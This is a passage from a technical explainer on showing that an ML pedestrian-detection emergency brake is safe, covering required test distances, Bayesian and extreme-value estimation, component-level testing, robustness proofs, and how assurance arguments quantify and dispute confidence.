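The distance depends heavily on which events count. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) counts only accidents with severe or fatal injuries. German motorways had 19,980 of these over 252.8 billion km in 2019. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) counts fatal accidents in Germany, and *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) repeats a RAND Corporation calculation for deaths in the United States.

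| Event | Average distance between events | Failure-free test at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, Germany | 3.85 million km | 11.5 million km |
| Severe or fatal accident, German motorways | 12.7 million km | 38 million km |
| Death, United States | 148 million km | 443 million km |
| Fatal accident, Germany | At least 250 million km | At least 750 million km |

Even a good brake can easily fail such a test. A brake with half the allowed failure rate passes only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the allowed rate passes about three-quarters of the time. The team can allow one failure if it drives 4.7 million km instead, or 18.3 million km for the German collision figure. The brake with a tenth of the allowed rate then passes 92% of the time.

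The team has to choose between these tests before testing starts. If it chooses the test that allows no failures, sees one, and only then extends the test to 4.7m, a brake whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore require a new test after a failure, usually with a modified system.

The 95% means that an unacceptable brake would probably have failed the test, not that this brake has a 95% chance of being acceptable. The level is also a choice. At 67%, which Betschinske and colleagues give as the level in ISO 21448's example, 1.1 million is enough, while 99% requires 4.6 million.

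### Independent kilometres, ordinary roads and a fixed model

The rule works only if the kilometres are independent. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* assumes that the correlation between stretches of road mostly disappears after ten metres. That may be reasonable for a passing reflection, but not for a lasting cause, such as a particular bridge whose shadow makes the detector report a pedestrian. A test car that never passes that bridge can drive millions of kilometres without a failure. Driving under a different bridge a thousand times adds little evidence beyond the first few passes.

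The test roads also have to resemble the roads customers will drive on. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) points out that a car that stays in easy traffic can drive a long way without a driver ever taking over, and still be unsafe in congestion. Ten million kilometres on motorways would barely test the pedestrian brake, because the car would meet hardly any pedestrians.

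Finally, the model must not change during the test because, strictly speaking, every update resets the test distance to zero. The hundred test cars drive about 420,000 km a month, so if the team updated the detector monthly, no version would complete even 4% of the test.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, describe a case in which test results from before a network changed might still count. If a simple safety subsystem without machine learning catches most of the network's errors, the car's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant as the network changes. They call this a first approximation, because retraining also changes which errors the subsystem has to catch. They also advise against predicting safety from a falling number of driver takeovers, although the trend is useful for planning.

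Engineers often replay recorded drives through new software. This reduces the test driving needed, provided the software is the only thing that has changed and the team has shown that the replay is accurate.

### Starting with some confidence

A team that has carefully verified its system already knows something about its failure rate before the road test. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates that the team updates with the test results.

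When a test produces no failures, the required test distance depends heavily on the prior, even between two priors that are both meant to be neutral. A flat prior, which favours no failure rate over another, gives the same 3m as before. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to very low rates, gives 1.9m. For the German collision figure, choosing the Jeffreys prior would reduce testing by about four million kilometres without any new evidence about the brake.

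Conservative Bayesian inference avoids choosing a complete prior. The team only makes a partial statement, such as "We are 90% confident that the brake fails no more than once in 38.5 million km", which is ten times better than the limit. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. Zhao and colleagues proved that this worst prior has just two possible failure rates. If the test is free of failures, one is the team's goal, ε, and the other lies just above the limit, p. The confidence after d kilometres is then:

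θ e^(−εd) / (θ e^(−εd) + (1 − θ) e^(−pd))

Here θ is the team's confidence before the test. With the goal and limit above, the distance needed to reach 95% is:

| Confidence before the test | Failure-free distance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12.6 million km |
| 80% | 6.7 million km |
| 90% | 3.2 million km |
| 95% | None |

Zhao and colleagues suggest obtaining θ from simulations, verification of safety subsystems and the record of similar systems, especially how many of those that passed the same checks later proved safe. Verification earlier in the lifecycle can thus replace millions of kilometres of driving.

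But the method is conservative only about what the team did not specify, so it does not correct an inflated θ. If the team sets θ at 90% when only half of comparable systems met such a goal, the formula gives 95% confidence after 3.2 million km without a failure, but only 68% is justified.

A single failure also greatly increases the distance the team must test. If nobody could build a brake that failed less than a thousandth as often as the limit allows, a team with a prior confidence of 90% would need 29.5 million km after one failure, far more than the 18.3 million km of the ordinary test that allows one failure. The distance is longer because the 90% might have been confidence in a nearly perfect brake, which would hardly ever fail, so the failure counts strongly against it.

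Betschinske and colleagues find no standard way to turn expert opinion or data from earlier systems into a prior, and recommend a flat prior until a standard exists. They also warn that a small change in software can make earlier experience unrepresentative. This is a serious problem for neural networks, because a team may have few comparable systems to learn from. Reporting the result for several values of θ would be safer than defending a single value.

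### Estimating collisions from near misses

Extreme value methods use the many events that almost became failures. Engineers choose a measure of how close each event came to failure, fit a curve to the most extreme values, and extend the curve to the point of failure.

Suppose a test fleet drives 100,000 km without a collision and records the shortest time to collision in each encounter. This time falls below 1 second 1,000 times, below 0.75 seconds 100 times and below 0.5 seconds 10 times, so the count drops by a factor of ten with each quarter of a second. If this pattern continues down to zero, where a collision occurs, the fleet would have 0.1 collisions per 100,000 km, or one per million kilometres. Real analyses allow curves of several shapes, and the estimate can change a great deal depending on which is chosen.

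Betschinske and colleagues describe studies of ordinary driving that estimated accident rates from how close vehicles came to colliding. The estimates agreed with accident statistics and took much less driving than a failure-free test, but they were sensitive to how closeness was measured. Others have proposed the same approach for ghost braking, measuring how close the system came to braking without cause. That measurement usually requires data from inside the system.

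The method assumes that collisions are a more extreme form of the recorded near misses. This is plausible for collisions caused by a driver braking slightly too late. But a detector that never recognises a road worker in reflective strips does not produce a series of increasingly close near misses before a collision, so the method can estimate a low collision risk until the vehicle first encounters such a worker.

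### Testing the parts instead of the whole car

Most kilometres contain no pedestrian, so they provide no evidence about how often a car fails to detect one. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) therefore separately estimates how often the car meets a relevant object and how often it fails on one. Suppose the car may have at most one collision per 100,000 km, and traffic data show that it meets fewer than one relevant object per 100 km. It may then fail on at most one object in 1,000. If the team wants 95% confidence overall and divides the permitted 5% error equally between the two estimates, it needs about 3,700 objects without a failure.

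A direct test would require driving 300,000 km, with at most about 3,000 such objects on the route. The split therefore does not reduce the number of encounters needed, but it lets the team collect them from recordings or on a test track without driving the empty kilometres in between. The team then has to show that these encounters are as difficult as those on the road.

Redundant sensors can reduce the number of encounters too. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. In the paper's simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times.

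1. The estimated miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. Each numerator is one higher than the count, because a sensor that has not failed yet may still do so.
2. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss. If their errors are independent, the probability is p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃, or about 1.1 in 100,000.
3. A team that tested only the complete car would need about 100,000 successful stops, without a single failure, to reach the same estimate.

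The example thus reduces the data needed by a factor of 100. However, it gives a best estimate rather than a 95% bound, and the result holds only if the sensors fail independently.

If heavy spray blinds two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, the car fails about ten times as often as estimated. A sample of 1,000 encounters would contain no such case about 90% of the time, so the data used for the estimate would usually not reveal the mistake. Ruling out a common cause that occurs once in 100,000 encounters would take 300,000 encounters by testing alone, so the team also needs knowledge about how the sensors work. Werling and colleagues start by assuming independence and include a separate analysis of dependent performance in their framework.

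Betschinske and colleagues add that a completely independent second channel is usually too expensive for an emergency brake. SMIRK would not benefit in the same way, because it brakes only if both its radar and its camera detect something.

### Why a thousand passed scenarios are not a failure rate

Scenario catalogues contain situations that people have thought of, and programs can now generate many more. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a program that uses a language model on a laptop to write scenarios from a system's requirements and a description of its surroundings. A second model checks them for flaws, and a simulator runs the improved versions. The program then varies the scenarios that caused trouble or writes new ones. In simulation, it found more edge cases and hazards than the methods it was compared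 with.

Generated obstacles don't have to look realistic. In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) use plain cubes of different sizes and record whether the vehicle crashes or stops safely.

Methods that generate test scenarios are good at finding weaknesses, but they don't measure failure rates. If a generator produces 10,000 scenarios and the car collides in 200, the 2% depends on the generator as well as the car. The generator deliberately looks for difficult cases, and a better one might have found 400 collisions with the same car. Even 10,000 passes wouldn't show that the car is safe, since the scenarios might all be variations of one easy crossing.

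To get a rate, engineers have to weight each scenario by how often it occurs. *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation* (2024) compares failing to detect the car in front, which happens to be there all the time, with failing to detect a zebra on a zebra crossing, which developers may reasonably leave as a remaining risk. With invented numbers for the pedestrian brake, the calculation looks like this:

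| Scenario | Occurrences per million km | Simulated runs with a collision | Collisions per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crosses in daylight | 200 | 0.01% | 0.02 |
| Child steps out between parked cars | 5 | 2% | 0.10 |
| Road worker in reflective strips | 0.5 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Total | | | 0.32 |

The total collision rate is one in about 3.1 million km, which is worse than the German figure. The rarest scenario accounts for most of that rate. The common scenario still needs a lot of testing, because showing that its collision rate is at most 0.01% takes about 30,000 runs without a collision.

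The total leaves out any scenario that nobody listed, so the real failure rate may be higher. The result also depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces the camera and the road. A car that stops for cubes of 40 and 60 centimetres might still hit one of 50, since behaviour does not always change smoothly between tested values. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they reviewed, including scenario tests, can completely replace driving on real roads.

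### Proving that small changes make no difference

A test tries individual inputs, while a robustness proof covers every input in a region, usually all images that differ only slightly from a given one. The property for an image x and a network f is:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in which no value differs from x by more than d

A toy detector takes two inputs between 0 and 1, the brightness of a figure (a) and of its background (b). Its two inner units compute max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a), and it reports a pedestrian if their sum is above 0.3. For an image with a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, the sum is 0.5, so the detector reports a pedestrian.

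A solver, the program that looks for the proof, searches for a permitted change that makes the network miss the pedestrian. With d = 0.05, a is at least 0.75 and b is at most 0.35. The first unit is then at least 0.4 and the second is always 0, so the sum stays above 0.3, which proves the property. With d = 0.12, the solver finds a counterexample at a = 0.68 and b = 0.42, where the sum is only 0.26. The solver can also run out of time without settling whether the property holds.

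The calculation was easy because the same unit was switched on throughout the region. If a unit could be on or off within the region, the solver may have to examine both cases, and 50 such units have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) reported in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that existing tools could handle either a limited number of neurons or a limited number of changing input values. A team using any tool should publish all three counts for its own detector, for instance 620 images proved, 90 counterexamples and 290 without an answer, because the 620 alone would not show how much remains unknown.

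The proof also assumes that the original answer was right. If the detector misses a woman in front of a hedge, the proof shows only that it will still miss her when the image changes slightly.

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) shows how proofs could help estimate a failure rate. It treats all possible inputs as points on a line, with a stretch around each tested input where the network's output is proved to stay the same. Suppose 100 stretches together cover 80% of the line and every point is equally likely to occur. If the network is right at each tested input, and the correct answer does not change within a stretch, the network can fail only in the remaining 20%, so its failure rate is at most 20%. Because the solver could be faulty or an assumption wrong, the researchers might be only 90% confident in this bound.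 Conservative Bayesian inference can use a bound held with partial confidence.

Proofs can fill the gaps when there is only one input. If each proof covers 2% of each input's range, one input takes 50 proofs, two take 2,500, and ten take almost 10¹⁷. A camera image has over a million inputs. Most combinations of their values are noise that no camera will ever record, so coverage of the images that occur on the road matters more than coverage of all possible images. But proofs cover only a tiny share of road images too. When the woman takes one step, many pixels change by far more than a typical d, so the next frame already lies outside the proved region, and an image of a road worker in reflective strips lies even further from it.

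For conventional software, engineers can sometimes argue that a program may contain no faults. Zhao, Banks and colleagues proposed a similar goal for neural networks, a model with no errors that better design or training could remove. Bensalem and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier proposal, no longer thought such a model likely in a real application, because failures are too easy to find. They recommended using verification to improve the network and then establishing a statistical guarantee for the whole system.

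## Combining the evidence into a safety argument

A test result, a robustness proof and a check for spurious cues each support a narrow claim about the pedestrian detector. In the assurance argument, engineers have to connect these claims to the conclusion that the car is acceptably safe.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions in a diagram

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Many teams draw their argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, explain its elements, which could look like this for the detector:

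| GSN element | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim to justify | The detector finds pedestrians well enough for the brake |
| Context | The conditions in which to read the claim | Rural roads in clear daylight, up to 70 km/h |
| Assumption | A condition taken as true | The car's camera produces images like those in the test |
| Strategy | How a goal divides into smaller ones | Argue separately about misses, position errors and spurious cues |
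| Smaller goal | A narrower claim | The detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
| Solution | The evidence | Results for 1,000 unseen pedestrians |

A "supported by" arrow links a goal to the strategy, smaller goals or evidence beneath it. An "in context of" arrow attaches assumptions and context. Most of the evidence consists of documents the team has already written during the lifecycle.

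The diagram does not show how the smaller goals combine, so Herd and colleagues want engineers to state this. Every smaller goal may have to hold, as with the limits on misses and position errors, or one may be enough, as when either of two independent systems can stop the car. In other cases, several pieces of evidence support the same claim. The type of combination matters because engineers who are 90% confident in each of two independent claims can be 81% confident that both are true, but 99% confident that at least one is.

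### Separate arguments for confidence

An argument can have a sensible structure and still rest on a bad test. In 2011, Richard Hawkins and colleagues proposed keeping the safety argument separate from the reasons for trusting it. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes how this works. The safety argument contains only claims, context and evidence. At certain places in the diagram, called assurance claim points, engineers attach a confidence argument about one of three things:

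- **Context.** Is the stated context valid? For example, do customers really use the brake only on rural roads in clear daylight?
- **Evidence.** Is the evidence sound? The labels in the test could be wrong, or the team could have tested a different version of the network from the one in the car.
- **Inference.** Does the claim follow from the evidence? A detector that misses 5% of people in a test may miss more on the road.

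Each confidence argument has to give grounds for the assertion, identify the remaining doubts and show that they are too small to cause concern.

Suppose a detector passes its test partly because most of the people in the images are standing at bus stops. The test result and the labels are correct, but the inference from the test to roads without bus stops is weak, so the team should attach its checks for spurious cues to that inference.

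### How doubts about the evidence affect a recall of 99.5%

Recall is the share of relevant objects that a model finds. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, developed a way to include doubts about the evidence in recall estimates. The following example uses illustrative numbers and a required recall of 98%. The model passes 39,800 test cases and fails 200, so its measured recall is 99.5%. Engineers check 1,000 labels and find 3 errors. They also assert that the test data are 99.5% representative of real use.

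The method uses subjective logic, which describes an opinion about a claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, calculate them from r observations in favour and s against:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The uncertainty is 1 with no observations and 0.00005 with 40,000. For the label check, r is 997 and s is 3, so the belief that a label is right is 997/1,002, or 99.5%.

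Doubts about the labels and the choice of data should make the engineers trust the test less. Herd and Burton use a rule called trust discounting, which multiplies the belief and disbelief from the test by the belief in whatever the test depends on. Everything left over becomes uncertainty. Applied to this example, the rule gives:

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result alone | 99.50% | 0.50% | 0.005% |
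| Including the label check | 99.00% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Including representativeness | 98.50% | 0.50% | 1.00% |

Engineers turn an opinion into a single estimate by adding part of the uncertainty to the belief. A common default is to count half of the uncertain 1% as success, which gives 99.0%.

The estimate is still above the required 98%, but its 95% lower confidence bound is not. The test alone would give a lower bound of about 99.4%. However, an uncertainty of 1% is equivalent to having run only about 200 test cases, which reduces the bound to about 97.6%. The evidence therefore does not show that the model meets the target.

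Running more tests would hardly help, since almost all of the uncertainty comes from the labels and the representativeness of the data. If the engineers asserted 99.9% representativeness instead of 99.5%, the lower bound would rise from 97.6% to about 98.3%, and the model would pass without another test, even though representativeness is the least well-supported number in the calculation. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) argue that some assurance uncertainty is inevitable because the environment and the system are complex, so engineers should be open about how strong their safety claims are.

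Herd and Burton applied the same approach to a network that recognised 470 of 480 German construction signs, a recall of 98%. Accounting for the small number of signs alone lowered the cautious estimate to 95.6%. Including the calibration of the network's confidence scores lowered it to 94%, although it is debatable whether poor calibration should reduce trust in a simple count of right answers. They then varied the assumed share of the operational design domain that the dataset covered. The lower bound was 91% at 99% coverage and 70% at 90% coverage. They acknowledge that further studies need to establish how well these figures match the real statistical uncertainty.

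Herd, Kelly and colleagues extend the arithmetic to whole GSN diagrams, including doubt about each reasoning step. In their example, every step has belief 0.95 and uncertainty 0.05. Even with perfect evidence, belief in the top claim is only 0.86, because the argument passes through three steps. With weaker evidence, it falls to 0.74.

### What a passed check on reasoning adds

Some unsound detectors pass a check for spurious cues. The more often this happens, the less a pass should raise confidence in a detector. The following numbers are illustrative.

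Before the check, the engineers think there is a 20% chance that the detector relies on a spurious cue. The check catches 60% of detectors that do, and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. For 1,000 such detectors, this means:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on a spurious cue | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Sound | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 800 detectors that pass, 80 rely on a spurious cue, so a pass lowers the chance that a detector relies on one from 20% to 10%. If the check catches only 20% of these unsound detectors, 160 of them pass along with the 720 sound ones. The chance then falls only to 160/880, or about 18%, so a pass gives the engineers very little evidence that a detector is sound.

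Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recommend judging evidence by comparing its probability if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. For example, if a sound detector passes a check 90% of the time and an unsound one passes it 40% of the time, the ratio is 2.25. If the unsound detector passes a second check 80% of the time and the sound one still passes 90% of the time, the ratio is only 1.125, so passing that check is weaker evidence. A check that sound and unsound detectors passed equally often would have a ratio of 1 and provide no evidence, even if its explanations looked sophisticated.

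A failed check raises the chance of a spurious cue to 60% with the better check and to 33% with the weaker one. The engineers may then be less sure than before whether the detector is sound, but on average a check reduces their uncertainty. Measured by entropy, the better check removes an average of 0.15 of the initial 0.72 bits, and the weaker one removes 0.01.

The engineers have to measure the catch rate, for example by running the check on detectors deliberately trained to rely on a spurious cue, as in tests of whether explanations are reliable. With only ten such detectors, a check that catches six could plausibly have a true catch rate from 26% to 88%, so the chance of a spurious cue after a pass could be from 17% down to 3%. That chance also depends on the initial 20%. If it had been 50%, a pass on the better check would still leave a 31% chance of a spurious cue.

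Repeating the check on the same detector may add nothing, because a check that missed a cue once will probably miss it again. A different check with the same catch rate and independent errors would lower the chance of a missed cue from 10% to about 5%.

A passed check reduces the engineers' assurance uncertainty because they know more about the detector, but it does not change the detector's weights. If four networks disagreed about an image of a child before the check, they will disagree just as much afterwards. Predictive epistemic uncertainty can fall only if the team acts on what it finds, for instance by collecting images of people away from bus stops and retraining. The team then has to repeat the check.

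### Defeaters and recorded counter-arguments

People who write an argument for safety tend to look for evidence that supports it. A defeater is a stated reason to doubt part of the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. A recording of the detector repeatedly missing children would rebut the claim that it detects children reliably. Test images of children taken on the same street as the training images would undercut the claim, because the test would be a poor reason to believe it, even though it may still be true.

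Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), argues that assurance cases worked well for traditional systems but were struggling with autonomous systems based on machine learning. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists side claims among the framework's building blocks. A side claim states an extra condition that a step in the argument depends on. For the pedestrian test, it might be that the images represent the roads where customers drive. Bloomfield and Rushby consider these conditions a common source of remaining doubt and want engineers to examine them explicitly.

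In Assurance 2.0, assessors check whether the argument is logically sound and whether the evidence justifies its claims. They also look for defeaters, each of which the team has to refute or accept as a residual doubt with negligible risk. They may estimate confidence as a probability only after these checks. The argument should be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. This is very demanding for a car on public roads, where an encounter with a pedestrian in an unusual coat might reveal such information.

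The pedestrian team's list could include the following entries:

| Defeater | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The detector responds to bus stops instead of people | Tests with the bus stops or the people removed | Refuted for bus stops, but not for other cues |
| Test and training images come from the same streets | New test on other roads | Open until the results are in |
| The detector misses road workers in reflective strips | None yet | Open, so the safety claim does not hold |
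| A bird covers the camera at the moment a person steps out | Estimate of how rarely this happens | Accepted as a residual doubt if the risk is negligible |

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, also records counter-arguments in its safety case. This lets an assessor see which objections the developers considered and revisit an answer when new evidence arrives.

One proposed measure of confidence is the number of defeaters a team has resolved out of the total. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes the notation, in which 3|5 means that three of five defeaters are resolved. Herd and Burton stress that this does not mean 60% confidence. The single open defeater about road workers may matter more than ten resolved ones, and a team could improve its score by listing and answering trivial objections.

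### Confidence after release

Driving can produce new evidence against a claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) attaches safety performance indicators to claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold counts as evidence against the claim.

The example is a detector for traffic cones at construction sites, which found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in its original test. In a driving simulator, the indicator counts a frame as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the program computes an opinion with the same formulas as before. If two of the ten are violations, belief is 8/12, disbelief 2/12 and uncertainty 2/12.

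The program then updates the confidence in the claim about the detector. Frames without violations raise belief slowly, while a violation immediately moves some of the belief to disbelief. This departs from ordinary Bayesian updating, but the researchers chose it so that a violation would prompt action quickly. If confidence stays low for long enough, the team could collect new data and retrain the detector.

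The simulator gives the program the position of every cone, but a car on the road would need another sensor or later labelling by people to count the cones or pedestrians that its detector misses. The method also assumes that successive groups of ten frames are independent, which is unrealistic when they show the same cones. A long, uneventful drive could therefore raise confidence much more than it should.

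### Disputes over numerical confidence

Some safety researchers object that a precise figure for confidence hides how subjective its inputs are. For example, nobody measured the 99.5% for representativeness, yet whether a model passes can depend on it. Asking how much to trust this figure only leads to another figure that needs justifying. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* cites the term "uncertainty escalator" for this potentially endless sequence.

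The arithmetic can also hide a serious weakness. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve methods for calculating confidence and constructed examples in which many of them gave implausible results. In one type of example, 19 of an argument's 20 subclaims are well supported and one is not. If the confidence is 95% for each of the 19 and 5% for the last, the average is 90.5%, which would look acceptable even if the last subclaim were that the detector recognises children.

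In another of their examples, the argument depends on a complete list of hazards. Reducing confidence in that list from 85% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that assessors using Assurance 2.0 would reject both arguments before calculating anything, because a subclaim with such low confidence cannot count as true. They also consider subjective logic unsuitable for their framework because it combines the search for counter-evidence, the test of soundness and the measurement of strength in one calculation. Their answer is convincing for a subclaim with 5% confidence, but it is less clear what assessors should do with one at 70%, where they would have to rely on their own judgement.

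The formula used to combine evidence can matter as much as the evidence. In an example by Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers are 95% confident from testing, and 90% confident from a separate analysis, that a program contains no unreachable code. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. The engineers are only 90% sure that the methods are adequately diverse and independent, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by 90% and get 89.5%, which is less than the confidence from testing alone. If the only doubt is about independence, the engineers could instead use the 95% from testing for the 10% chance that the methods are not independent, which gives about 99%.

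Neural networks make independence especially hard to justify. A team may use the same 1,000 images to measure recall, calibration and reliance on spurious cues. If none of these images shows reflective strips, all three results can look good because of that omission. Herd, Kelly and colleagues name shared datasets as an open problem for their method. They also cite a study of why quantitative methods are still little used, in which the main concern was the extra effort combined with inadequate guidance.

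The case for using numbers is that words can be just as misleading. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which contributed to its failure. They also cite the Challenger space shuttle disaster as a case where numbers misled. Engineers had serious concerns before the launch about seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

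Numbers also show how much it matters whether the argument is right. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two possibilities as follows:

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Here P is the confidence in the argument. Suppose, for illustration, that the brake causes one collision per 10 million km if the argument is right and one per 100,000 km if it is wrong. At 95% confidence, the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 10, or about 0.6 collisions per million km. Five-sixths of this risk comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. Making the brake ten times safer if the argument is right would reduce the total only to about 0.5, while raising confidence to 99% would reduce it to 0.2.

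This is a good reason to work on labels, representativeness and spurious cues as well as on the measured miss rate. The conclusion is the same whether confidence is 95% or 90%. Numerical confidence is more useful for comparisons like this than as a pass mark. The pedestrian team could calculate the result for several plausible values of each subjective input and report which ones change the decision. If the brake passes at 99.9% representativeness and fails at 99.5%, the team needs better evidence about the roads before it can claim a pass.
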